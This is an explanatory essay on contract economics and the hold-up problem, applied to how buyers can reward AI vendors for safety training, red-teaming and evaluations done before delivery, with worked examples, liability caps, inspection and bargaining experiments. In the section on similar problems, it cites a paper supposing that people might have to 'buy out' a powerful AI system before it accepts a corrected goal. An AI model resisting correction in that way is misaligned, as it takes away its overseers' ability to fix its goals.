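# Contracts that reward AI vendors for investing in safety before delivery

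## Why AI sellers may underinvest in safety before delivery

In economics, a hold-up problem arises when one side of a deal has to spend money before the two sides have firmly settled the return. Once the money is spent, the other side can bargain that return down. A seller who expects this spends less, or nothing, even on work that would be worth more than it costs. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, name two conditions that make the problem especially hard to overcome: the parties cannot prove the investment to a court, and the investment is worth more inside the relationship than outside it.

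A hospital group or government department that buys an AI system is also buying the safety work behind it, and the vendor has to pay for most of that work before the sale. It is hard to write a contract that still rewards the vendor for doing it. Economists developed the theory of hold-up for trade in general, with examples such as car bodies and printing presses, and it applies to AI vendors only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

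### The order of events

Suppose a hospital group wants a system to answer patients' questions, and a vendor could build one. The two first sign a contract, or at least reach an understanding. The vendor then makes its upfront safety investment, which is the money and effort it spends making the system safer before delivery and payment. Finally, the vendor delivers the system and the hospital group pays.

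Before delivery, a vendor can invest in safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to send a patient with chest pain to a doctor instead of guessing. It can also invest in red-teaming, where it pays people to attack the system and find its failures before outsiders do. The vendor also has to run evaluations, which are tests that measure, for instance, how often the system gets a drug dose wrong. By delivery, the vendor has already paid for the staff and computing time, whatever the buyer then decides. By contrast, the buyer can pay for monitoring and repairs after delivery month by month, and stop paying if the vendor stops doing the work.

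Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, uses the same timeline for any seller and buyer: they meet at date 0, the seller can invest at date 1, and they trade at date 2. He distinguishes investment that lowers the seller's own costs from "cooperative" investment, which raises the value of the good to the buyer. Most safety work is cooperative, since it reduces wrong doses for the hospital group without lowering the vendor's delivery costs. Schmitz adds that cooperative investment is the natural case when the seller makes the good at date 1, since there may then be no further cost at date 2. This roughly describes an AI system, which costs far more to build than to deliver.

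### A worked example

An investment is efficient when it adds more value than it costs, counting both parties together and ignoring who gets what. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital group would value the system at 10 (in millions of dollars, say) without the safety work and at 22 with it, and that the work costs the vendor 8. The work is efficient because it adds 12 and costs 8, leaving the two parties together 4 better off.

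Whether the vendor underinvests depends on the price. Suppose for now that the two sides settle the price only after the work is done, that the vendor has no other buyer, and that delivery is free. The usual assumption in this literature is the Nash bargaining solution, under which each party gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of whatever the deal adds. Here neither party has anything without a deal, so each gets half of the deal's value.

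If the vendor skips the safety work, it gets half of 10, which is 5. If it does the work, it gets half of 22, which is 11, but it has already spent 8, so it is left with 3. Investing would raise its revenue by 6 but cost 8, so it does not invest. The hospital group then gets 5 instead of 11, which makes it the biggest loser from its own ability to bargain hard after the work is done.

The vendor has even less reason to invest in safety if the buyer can name the price. The buyer then offers next to nothing whether or not the vendor has done the work, so a vendor that invested would lose the 8 it spent. At the other extreme, a vendor that can name the price charges 10 for the untested system or 22 for the tested one. It invests, because the tested system leaves it with 14 after costs. In this example, a vendor will not do the work if it expects to get less than two-thirds of the system's value,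 because testing costs 8 and adds 12 to that value.

In practice, a vendor can choose how much to spend on safety, such as whether to hire five red-teamers or fifty. By the same logic, it will then spend too little rather than nothing. A vendor that keeps half the value stops spending when one more dollar adds two dollars to the system's value to the buyer, although the two parties together would gain from continuing until another dollar added only one.

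The severity of the problem therefore depends heavily on who has the bargaining power. Schmitz points out that there is no accepted theory of which bargaining game the parties will play. The even split is a convention, so the theory's numbers are less reliable than they look. A leading AI developer that sells the same model to everyone at a posted price is close to the case where the seller names the price. If its customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, hold-up gives it little reason to skimp on safety. Hold-up is a more plausible concern when a vendor tailors a system to one large customer, such as a defence ministry or a hospital group, that can walk away or delay at the last minute.

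Agreeing on the price at the start is not enough to make the vendor invest in safety. If the contract pays 15 on delivery of a system, the vendor keeps all 15 by skipping the safety work and only 7 by doing it. The vendor therefore skips the work, and a buyer who expects this will not sign at 15. The buyer would like the contract to pay 15 if the vendor did the safety work properly and much less if it did not, but a court can enforce that clause only if it can tell the difference. In the hard cases, the safety work is observable but not verifiable, meaning both parties can see how good it was but neither can prove it to a judge.

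In this example, one party pays for the investment and the other gets all of its direct benefit. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment on this kind of investment with 960 participants, in which some contracts did better than standard theory predicts.

### When the vendor can still invest during the talks

The example also assumes that investment ends before bargaining starts. Che and Sákovics think this is often wrong. In their illustration, the US Department of Defense may open talks on a weapons system and then hold out until the contractor develops a better technology. AI vendors can also keep training and testing during negotiations.

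The chance of another round of talks can give the vendor a reason to do the safety work before the first round. Suppose the vendor brings an untested system to today's talks, and the hospital group believes that if those talks fail, the vendor will do the safety work before the next round. If there is a 60% chance of a next round, the hospital group can expect 6.6 from waiting (60% of 11) and the vendor can expect 1.8 (60% of 3). A deal today on the untested system is worth 10 in total, only 1.6 more than waiting. They split that 1.6 equally, so the vendor gets 2.6. It would have got 3 by doing the safety work before today's talks, so it does the work. With these figures, the vendor does better by doing the work first when the chance of another round is above one half.

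This result is a reason for caution about claiming that hold-up must prevent safety work, but it depends on what the buyer expects. If the hospital group believes that the vendor will never do the work, it has no reason to wait, the vendor gets 5 for the untested system as before, and the belief proves correct. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same game. Even in the equilibrium where the vendor does the work, it keeps only 3 of the 14 that the two parties create together, so it is just as exposed to hold-up as before.

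### Where the idea came from

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, gave the classic statement of the hold-up problem. They took the term "hold up" from Victor Goldberg's writing on government regulation and credited Oliver Williamson with pathbreaking work on the subject earlier in the 1970s. In their example, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 a day to run. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner will accept because no one else would pay more. The owner can therefore lose nearly $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose more, so what the seller could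 earn elsewhere (its outside option) limits how much the buyer can cut the price.

Their answer was that, as equipment becomes more specialised to one customer, the costs of contracting generally rise faster than the costs of common ownership, so the two firms become more likely to merge. The best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* describes a more complicated history than the textbook version. In 1919 Fisher was about to build a lot of capacity that would be worth much less to any other carmaker. To protect Fisher, General Motors promised to buy all its closed bodies from the company for ten years, at a price based on cost plus a return on Fisher's capital. In 1922 General Motors wanted new body plants next to its own assembly plants, which the contract did not provide for, and it could not threaten to buy elsewhere.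 Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to put up half of the extra capital and keep the old price formula, which was now very profitable for Fisher. In 1926 General Motors bought the rest of the company.

The contract was meant to protect the seller from holdup, but it ended with the seller holding up the buyer. Terms that protect an AI vendor's safety spending could carry the same risk.

Economists still argue about the facts of the case. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 essay started the research on why firms exist, doubted that hold-up mattered much, because firms usually have future business to protect. Klein accepts that reputation and contract terms prevent most hold-ups, but replies that reputations have limited value and that eventually something happens that the contract did not cover. He also objects to Williamson's description of hold-up as a kind of deceit, because it can occur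 without anyone lying. In the hospital example, nobody even has to behave badly, since the vendor foresees the bargaining and does less testing.

In his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Williamson placed his own work among theories of how parties govern a relationship after signing, and property rights theory among those that try to get the incentives right beforehand. Grossman and Hart founded the property rights approach in 1986 with *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, which treated ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When one firm buys that right, the other loses it, and the loss creates its own distortions. Merger is therefore an imperfect remedy for hold-up: General Motors gained control of Fisher's decisions but weakened Fisher's profit incentive. Most buyers of AI must rely on the contract instead, since a hospital group, for example, cannot buy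 a leading AI developer. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) observed that parties often cannot describe future circumstances well enough for a court to check later which occurred, and asked how far terms for revising the deal could make up for this.

### Two other problems that look similar

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies contract theory to a different problem in AI safety. It compares the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. A designer who rewards a robot for moving boxes but forgets to mention the vase in its path is like an employer whose contract leaves a gap, except that a human worker would know to walk around the vase. The paper also discusses hold-up, in the sense that people might one day have to "buy out" a powerful system to get it to accept a corrected goal. In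 this analogy the AI system is the party that needs the right incentives, whereas in the hospital example that party is the company selling the system.

Harm to third parties is easier to confuse with hold-up because it also leads to too little safety work. A different safety measure might also cost 8, but make it harder for criminals to misuse the hospital group's system to defraud people who have never been its patients. It is worth 3 to the hospital group and 10 to those strangers. The total benefit is 13, but the hospital group and the vendor together gain only 3. They will not agree to pay for the measure, even if their contract is well written and fully enforced, because the people who benefit most are not parties to it. If the law made the hospital group compensate victims, it would bear part of the strangers' losses and be willing to pay to avoid them.

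The remedies for hold-up and for harm to outsiders can overlap. Economists often propose corrective taxes or subsidies for harm to outsiders, but usually think them unnecessary where the affected parties can bargain with each other. In *Can Coasean Bargaining Justify Pigouvian Taxation?*, Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2006) found an exception in cases of hold-up. When a court cannot verify the investment and nothing can stop the parties from renegotiating once the money is spent, a corrective tax may restore the incentive to invest. A subsidy for safety work could then be justified even if every benefit went to the buyer, though the government would need a way to verify that the work had been done.

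## What an AI contract can and cannot enforce

A court can enforce a safety promise only if someone can prove that the vendor broke it, and only up to the amount the court can make the vendor pay. A contract for an AI system can therefore fail to protect safety work for three reasons.

Sometimes the buyer cannot see the work. The hospital group receives answers from the vendor's model but does not know how many hours the vendor spent testing it, so the vendor can save money by testing less. Economists call this moral hazard. At other times the work is observable but not verifiable, meaning the buyer can see it but cannot prove it in court, which is the situation behind hold-up. And sometimes the hospital group has enough proof, such as a log or a signed test report, but would recover so little in court that the vendor can afford to break its promise.

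### How much a broken promise costs

Enforcement is limited when a court can make a party that breaks the contract pay at most some amount D. A contract may set D directly by capping liability. D also depends on the vendor's assets and insurance, because a court cannot collect money that the vendor does not have.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the contract pays 15 for a system with the safety work, that the work costs the vendor 8, and that the hospital group can always prove whether the vendor did it. A vendor that skips the work saves 8 and pays D, so it does the work only if D is at least 8. A cap on D equal to the price is high enough, but a cap at half the price, 7.5, is too low. Even a D of 15 is too low if the hospital group has only an even chance of proving the breach, since the vendor then expects to pay 7.5.

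Enforcement is much weaker against large, unlikely losses. Suppose the safety work would instead remove a 2% chance of an accident that costs the hospital group 1,000. The work is worth 20 to the group. But if the group can sue only after an accident, and D is 15, a vendor that skips the work expects to pay 2% of 15, or 0.3.

Economists have mostly studied two extremes. Under an at-will contract, the seller can walk away without penalty, so D is zero. Under specific performance, the court orders the seller to deliver what the contract specifies, which has the same effect as a D too large for the seller to risk. *How (Not) to Purchase Novel Goods and Services* (Schmitz, 2022) summarises earlier research as showing that at-will contracts can leave the parties with too little reason to invest, and that specific performance may solve this problem. The paper's own model, which leaves out hidden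 investment, shows that strong enforcement can also do harm, because the court will order delivery even if the seller discovers after signing that the good costs more to make than it is worth. Safety work poses a more basic problem, because a court that can order a vendor to deliver a system still cannot order a quality of testing that it has no way to check.

### Four promises a vendor might make

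If a vendor promises a red-team exercise before delivery, invoices and a report can prove that it took place, but the attackers' effort is harder to prove. An experienced buyer may see from the report that they stuck to easy prompts, but a judge would probably hear two experts disagree, so the vendor can keep its promise with a cheap exercise. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises buyers to secure the right to run red-team tests themselves, with acceptance criteria in the contract, which replaces a promise about effort with a result that both sides can measure.

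A benchmark score is easier to prove. Because an AI system's outputs vary from run to run, Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests statistical thresholds on an agreed set of test cases instead of a single successful demonstration. But the score covers only what the test measures, and a vendor that knows the cases can prepare the system for them.

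A score also describes the system on only one date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. When she queried one model again under the same name a year later, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large. A year-old audit would therefore have overstated the bias.

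A promise that the system will almost never fail catastrophically is the hardest to enforce. To be 95% confident that a system recommends a fatal dose less than once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs to check about 30,000 answers and find no fatal doses. The hospital group may not be able to afford that much testing, and the vendor may not know the true rate either. A single patient's death would not prove that the rate was higher than promised, and the loss may be far above D.

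Finally, the vendor may promise to use its best model and then secretly send some questions to a cheaper one. The hospital group sees only the answers, which vary even when the model stays the same. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues tried many ways to detect such substitution in 2025 and concluded that it is hard to do from the responses alone. Mayer Brown's lawyers recommend that contracts give buyers access to logs and to model and version identifiers. If the vendor records these honestly, the buyer could use them to prove that a substitution breached the contract.

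### What AI contracts contain

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study, covers consumer terms. Pairs of readers coded the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six providers disclaimed warranties, which are promises that a product meets some standard, gave no assurance of performance, accuracy or stability, and reserved the right to change the service without notice.

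Pandit and colleagues left out enterprise contracts, which matter more for a hospital group but have thinner evidence. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study in which 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for software as a service (software that customers rent over the internet). Large buyers can get better terms. The Licensing Journal's *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) describes more deals with accuracy thresholds, benchmark commitments and duties to fix poor outputs. This is a law firm's impression of the market, and firms with sophisticated clients probably see more of these terms than most customers get.

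Vendors usually base D on fees. In the 2026 benchmark from Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, 96% of software-as-a-service agreements capped general liability at one times the fees. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that the major enterprise AI providers typically cap damages at the fees for the preceding twelve months. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a clause in Anthropic's terms that sets the cap at the greater of the amount the customer paid and $100.

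In the hospital example, a cap of one times the full price would be enough to make the vendor do the safety work, provided the hospital group could prove a breach. The twelve-month cap may not be enough. If the hospital group pays its 15 in three yearly instalments, D is 5, and the vendor gains by skipping safety work that costs 8. Both caps fall far short of a loss of 1,000. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that fees may be small compared with the harm that autonomous AI agents could cause. Some contracts therefore set "supercaps", higher limits for particular kinds of harm, such as data breaches.

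A higher cap raises D only if the vendor can pay. Vendors sometimes promise an indemnity, a commitment to cover the customer's losses from certain claims. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* warns that insurers are increasingly limiting or excluding cover for AI-related losses, so a small vendor may be able to pay much less than its indemnity promises.

Protection against model changes is also weak. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, in documentation they could edit at any time. In both cases she could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four models she had audited a year earlier and withdrawn a third from the access route she had used, and the fourth model's bias had changed.

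National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) says that buyers often cannot verify a system's accuracy or bias, and suggests that they rely on warranties instead. A warranty lets the buyer sue without showing how the vendor tested the system. But the buyer still has to prove that the outputs fell short, which requires the verification it often cannot do.

### Paying for measured results

If a court cannot judge the vendor's effort, the contract can pay for a result that depends on it. Mayer Brown's lawyers give the example of a process in which each second saved is worth $100 a month to the buyer. The contract could pay the firm that installs the AI system a bonus of $50 a month for each second it saves. The firm then has a reason to work, but it will stop too early because it receives only half the gain.

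*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) shows how to set such payments when a provider can secretly use a cheaper model. The buyer wants answers from the provider's best model and cannot see which model the provider uses, but an automatic evaluator scores each answer. Before the work starts, the buyer commits to a payment for every possible score. A payment can be zero, but the provider never owes the buyer money.

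Their main result is that the best contract is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test asks whether the scores look like those of the best model, and the provider gets paid if they do. The smallest sum that works is

payment = b / (1 − FP − FN)

where b is the most that the provider could save by using a cheaper model, FP is the chance that a cheaper model passes the test, and FN is the chance that the best model fails it. The buyer does not need to know the provider's actual costs, only the upper limit b. The more alike the models' scores are, the more errors even the best test makes, and the larger the payment has to be.

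The same formula applies to safety work the vendor does after signing. Suppose the hospital group's acceptance test passes a system with the safety work 90% of the time and a system without it 40% of the time. The work raises the vendor's chance of payment by 50 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 16 to justify spending 8 on the work. At a payment of 16, the hospital group pays 14.4 on average and keeps 7.6, while the vendor keeps 6.4 after costs. Both do better than the 5 they would each get from the system without the safety work. But if that system would pass 70% of the time, the payment has to rise to 40, and the hospital group would pay 36 on average, which is more than the system is worth.

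A larger D makes a poor test less expensive to use. Saig and colleagues rule out negative payments, which in effect sets D at zero. Suppose instead that a vendor whose system fails the test has to pay the hospital group 20. Even with the weaker test, the group then needs to pay only 20 for a pass, and its average bill falls from 36 to 16.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from benchmark data for the Llama 2 family of models but did not try them on a real provider. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed the more expensive contract, because the large and small models had closer pass rates on it. Uncertainty about the provider's costs raised the required payment by about 15%.

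This approach works less well when harms are rare, because safe and unsafe systems then look alike in most tests. Suppose the safety work cuts dangerous answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the hospital group pays only if a test finds none. In a test of 100 answers, the safer system passes 99% of the time and the less safe one 90%, so the payment has to be about 94. With 1,000 answers, the pass rates are 90% and 37%, and a payment of 15 is enough. If both systems gave dangerous answers a hundred times less often, the hospital group would need to test 100,000 answers to get the same result.

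Someone also has to grade those answers. In the 2026 paper by Saig and colleagues, the buyer first looks at a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or a small set of tests, and then decides whether to pay for a closer evaluation. This can save money, but in one of their examples the cost of checking equals the whole gain from good work. Good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the first signal reveals nothing and a proper evaluation costs 1, so the buyer ends up with nothing whether or not it asks for good work.

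A buyer could try to save more by evaluating at random. In theory, it could make its expected evaluation cost as small as it liked by checking very rarely and promising an enormous payment to a provider that passes. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and rule it out by limiting what the buyer can promise. Limited enforcement is another reason to do so, because a provider should not count on a payment larger than a court would enforce.

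A contract cannot motivate safety work that the vendor finished before signing, unless the vendor expected such a contract when it did the work. For example, a vendor may complete a model's safety training in March and meet the hospital group in June. A contract that pays for good test results would reward that training, even if the vendor had not expected the contract in March. By June, however, the hospital group would prefer to test the system and bargain over the price, which brings back the hold-up problem.

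### When the buyer can leave at any time

Many customers buy AI by subscription and can cancel when they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can ruin a contract that would otherwise work. If the buyer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the provider gets a single payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the one that reaches a success at the lowest cost. In the paper's data on two older Anthropic models, the better model succeeded on 61% of programming tasks and the cheaper one on 50%, but the better model cost more than three times as much to run, so the provider would choose the cheaper one.

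A contract that pays only if every task succeeds fails for a different reason. A buyer that leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to pay for the better model.

The proposed contract sets one payment in advance and applies a test whenever the buyer leaves. The provider gets the payment if its record is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. If the models' pass rates are 61% and 50%, a single success earns the payment, but one success and one failure narrowly miss it. An honest provider can therefore go unpaid through bad luck. A more lenient test makes that less likely, but the buyer then has to promise a larger payment. The payment also has to be large enough to remove the temptation to cheat, whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave.

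This scheme is poorly suited to upfront safety work. A provider that uses a cheaper model saves a little on each answer, so it has saved little if the buyer leaves early. But a vendor that skips safety work has saved the full 8 before the first answer. If the hospital group could leave after one answer, and the safety work cut dangerous answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the payment would have to be nearly 9,000. A minimum term, or a large acceptance test before the hospital group can leave, would reduce the payment.

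Velasevic and colleagues assume that the buyer has enough bargaining power to propose this kind of contract, and they do not model competition between providers. A hospital group might negotiate such a contract, but a small clinic on standard terms would not.

### Random inspection

Inspection works better for rare harms because the buyer can check the vendor's work without waiting for an accident. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a buyer that pays the vendor a share of the system's value and inspects with some probability. An inspection reveals whether the vendor took the required safety measures. A vendor that skipped them loses its payment if the buyer inspects or if harm occurs.

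If harm is rare enough, no contract that pays the vendor a share of the system's value can induce safe behaviour without inspection. In the simplest case, this happens when the chance that skipping the safety measures causes harm is below the cost of those measures divided by the system's value. With a cost of 8 and a value of 22, the threshold is about 36%. Below that, the vendor skips the measures even if the contract lets it keep the system's entire value when no harm occurs.

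The more the vendor stands to lose, the less often the buyer has to inspect. Suppose that skipping the work causes harm 1% of the time. If the vendor's payment is 15, the hospital group has to inspect at least 53% of the time. Raising the payment to 20 lowers this minimum to 39%. If the payment stays at 15 but a court could also impose a penalty of 15 on a vendor that skipped the work, the minimum falls to 26%.

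Fallah and Jordan also show that when inspection becomes more expensive, the buyer inspects less and pays the vendor more. A buyer with many vendors and few inspectors may stop checking the vendors that are expensive to inspect. In their case study, the vendors differed only in the cost of inspecting them, and the buyer did best by not inspecting many of the expensive ones. This gives vendors a reason to make themselves hard to inspect, which is a concern in AI because developers keep training data and methods secret.

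An inspector can examine records of work the vendor did before signing, so a vendor that expects an inspection has a reason to do that work. But the model relies on a clear yes-or-no finding that determines payment, and an inspector can more easily confirm that a red-team exercise took place than judge whether it was any good. The buyer also has to stick to its inspection plan. Once the vendor has done the work, the buyer would save money by not sending an inspector, and a vendor that foresees this has less reason to do the work. The audit rights that law firms recommend do not solve this problem, because they allow the buyer to inspect but do not commit it to doing so.

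### Liability law in place of contract terms

If a contract sets no useful penalty, the law may impose one. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) ask who should pay when an AI error harms a third party, such as a patient: the system's developer or the professional who used it (the "operator"). In their model, the developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the operator cannot see how much. The operator decides whether to buy the system, whether to pay to check its recommendation, and whether to act on that recommendation.

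If the operator is liable, it bears the full cost of any harm, so it checks and acts efficiently. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy beyond the freely available baseline, because the operator would not see the improvement and so would not pay for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but too little. The operator, meanwhile, may check too little because someone else will pay for the harm. An operator that worries about its reputation may instead refuse to use a system it should have used with checks.

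Operator liability can be the better rule only when checking is worth the effort and the baseline technology is moderately accurate. Once the baseline is accurate enough for operators to stop checking, developer liability is better because it still encourages investment. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the recommendation. With this option available, operator liability is best in even fewer situations, but a court has to verify whether the operator checked and, in some cases, what the check revealed.

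Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends dividing liability by control, so that the vendor is liable for producing the system's output and the customer for how it uses it. This is sensible when one party clearly caused the loss. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, an accident can depend on both the developer's investment in safety and the operator's checking, and protecting either party from liability weakens its reason to take care. The model also assumes the liable party pays for the harm in full. A developer that could pay for only a small part of the harm would have less reason to invest.

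De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability leads to both efficient investment and efficient use if everyone can see how accurate the system is, because operators will pay more for a safer system. But in their model the developer sets the price and keeps the whole gain from its investment, unlike the vendor in the hospital example, which has to share it.

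## What the seller could earn elsewhere

A vendor that has to share the gain from its safety work can still get a better price if other buyers want the system. Like the second publisher in the printing press example, these buyers set a minimum price. If a chain of private clinics would pay 10 for the vendor's system, the hospital group cannot get it for 9.

The seller's outside option, written w, is what it would get by leaving this buyer and dealing with someone else. Its disagreement payoff is what it receives while the talks continue without agreement. For the vendor, a contract with the clinics is an outside option, since signing it would end the talks with the hospital group. If the vendor rents out idle computers by the week while the hospital group decides, the rent is a disagreement payoff. A vendor can have a very good outside option and still earn nothing during the talks.

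### Two bargaining rules

Let v be the system's value to the buyer and β the seller's share of whatever the two sides bargain over, which is one half if they are equally strong. If w is the seller's disagreement payoff, the seller gets w plus its share of what the deal adds:

price = w + β(v − w)

When the shares are equal, this rule is called splitting the difference. It is the Nash bargaining solution from the earlier example, except that w is no longer zero.

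If w is only an option to leave, the rule is

price = the larger of βv and w

This is the "deal-me-out" rule, and it depends on which threats a buyer should believe. Suppose the hospital group and the vendor would settle on 11 for the safe system if there were no other buyers. The vendor then says the clinics would pay 10, and threatens to sell to them unless it gets more than 11. The hospital group can ignore this threat, because the vendor would earn less by leaving. If the clinics would pay 14, the threat is believable and the hospital group has to match that price. It need not pay more than 14, since the vendor then has no reason to leave.

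Splitting the difference makes sense if the vendor collects w during a deadlock, or if the talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a budget freeze, and leave the vendor to fall back on w.

The bargaining rule can determine whether the vendor does the safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that other buyers would pay 4 for the system without the work and 10 with it, and that the vendor can serve only one customer. As before, the system is worth 10 to the hospital group without the work and 22 with it, and the work costs 8. With equal shares, splitting the difference gives the vendor 7 without the work and 16 with it. The vendor invests because the gain of 9 exceeds the cost. Deal-me-out gives it 5 without the work and 11 with it, the same as if there were no other buyers. The gain of 6 is less than the cost, so the vendor does not invest. If the hospital group can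 set the price, it offers just enough to keep the vendor from leaving, which is 4 without the work and 10 with it. The gain is again 6, and the vendor does not invest.

Without other buyers, the vendor would invest in safety only if it received at least two-thirds of the system's value. Other buyers reduce that share to one-third if the parties split the difference, but under deal-me-out it remains two-thirds. With equal shares, the vendor would invest under deal-me-out only if other buyers would pay at least 13 for the safe system.

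The assumption that the vendor can serve only one customer matters a great deal for AI. It is reasonable if the vendor has few engineers to install the system, or if the hospital group insists on exclusive use. But a vendor that can sell copies of the same model to everyone earns money from other buyers whether or not it reaches a deal with the hospital group. It can't use those sales as a threat in bargaining, but they help pay for safety work. Under an even split, the safety work would bring in 6 more from the hospital group and 6 more from the other buyers, and the total of 12 exceeds its cost.

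### Which rule people follow

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected that economists had often naively treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. They compared this convention with deal-me-out in a laboratory game of alternating offers, and deal-me-out predicted the outcomes well by comparison.

Later experiments give deal-me-out some support, but they also suggest that many people just want an equal split. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, let 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain much more freely. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money, and could chat and make offers at any time. In one round, every hen was equally productive, and if the pair failed to agree, one participant would keep 90 hens and the other 30. Splitting the difference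 would give the stronger participant 105 hens (90 plus half of the remaining 30). Deal-me-out would give that participant 90, and an equal split would give 75.

About 87% of pairs reached agreement in that round. In roughly a fifth of those agreements, someone accepted less than they would have got by refusing. Across all twelve bargaining situations, an equal division of earnings was the most common agreement. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, while the Nash solution did poorly. People rarely agreed to an equal division when it would have cost one of them 62% or more of their fallback payoff.

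These results count against splitting the difference, but they are weaker evidence for the reasoning behind deal-me-out. Navarro and Veszteg treated the outside option and the disagreement payoff as the same thing, so participants may have ignored modest outside options because they preferred equal earnings rather than because they recognized that threats to leave were not credible. In most pairs that failed to agree, the weaker bargainer refused to earn less than the stronger one.

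In Morita and Servátka's *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (2018), the buyer names the price. A seller could first spend 10 tokens to create an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the session. The buyer then offered the seller part of 100 tokens, and the seller could accept or refuse. A purely selfish buyer would offer exactly the value of the outside option, or nothing if the seller had none. The 101 student buyers behaved quite differently:

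| Value of outside option | Average offer if the seller bought it | Average offer if the seller did not | Sellers who bought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 38 | 44% |
| 35 | 44 | 38 | 57% |
| 65 | 56 | 45 | 84% |

The two smaller options raised the average offer by less than they cost. The largest one raised it by 11 but left it below 65, and a third of the sellers who had bought that option rejected their offers. Morita and Servátka note that many offers were close to either half the total or the outside option, as deal-me-out predicts. But offers also rose significantly when the option was worth 35, which deal-me-out does not predict because 35 is less than half the total.

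Other experiments fit exact rules less closely. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that the data largely refuted game-theoretic predictions, although behaviour tended to move in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted. One possible explanation is that participants felt they had no right to exploit an advantage the experimenter had given them. But in Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, participants earned their disagreement payoffs and still made too little use of a strong position.

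In the hospital example, the outside values of 4 and 10 are both slightly less than half of what the system is worth to the hospital group. The experiments suggest that these values would add little to the price, so the vendor would probably skip the safety work. But students dividing small sums are an imperfect guide to how procurement managers behave, and Morita and Servátka themselves suspect that fairness concerns may be weaker when managers act for their firms.

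### Safety that other buyers do or do not want

Even a high outside option rewards safety work only to the extent that the work raises it. If the clinics would pay 10 for the system with or without the work, splitting the difference gives the vendor 16 with the work and 10 without it. The gain of 6 is too small for the vendor to invest.

General safety also raises what other buyers would pay. Hospitals, banks and law firms can all use a model trained to admit when it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Specific safety is valuable to only one buyer. For example, the vendor might test the system against the hospital group's own list of approved drugs and specialist referral rules, which no other buyer uses.

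Some safety work lowers the system's value to other buyers who want fewer restrictions. The hospital group may want a model that refuses every question about lethal doses, since a patient in crisis might be asking. A poison-control centre or a toxicology laboratory needs those answers and would pay less for a model that withholds them.

Suppose each kind of work costs 8 and raises the system's value to the hospital group from 10 to 22. The table below shows how much each kind would add to the vendor's revenue, assuming equal shares in the two middle columns.

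| Kind of safety work | What other buyers would pay, before and after | Splitting the difference | Deal-me-out | Buyer names the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4, then 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Specific | 4, then 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Restrictive | 4, then 2 | 5 | 6 | −2 |

The vendor earns back its cost only on general safety work, and only when the parties split the difference. A hospital group that can set the price would even pay the vendor 2 less after the vendor had added the restrictions the group wanted. The vendor can avoid that loss by keeping a copy of the model from before the restrictive training, because it could still sell that copy to others for 4.

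This can lead a vendor to choose the wrong work. Suppose it could spend its 8 on specific testing that adds 14 to the hospital group's value, or on general training that adds 12. The testing is better for the two parties together, because the hospital group will use the system. But if they split the difference, the vendor gains only 7 from the testing and 9 from the training.

General safety also has to be visible to other buyers. If the clinics cannot tell a model that flags questions it cannot answer from one that makes up answers, they will pay the same for both, and the training will improve the vendor's bargaining position no more than specific testing would.

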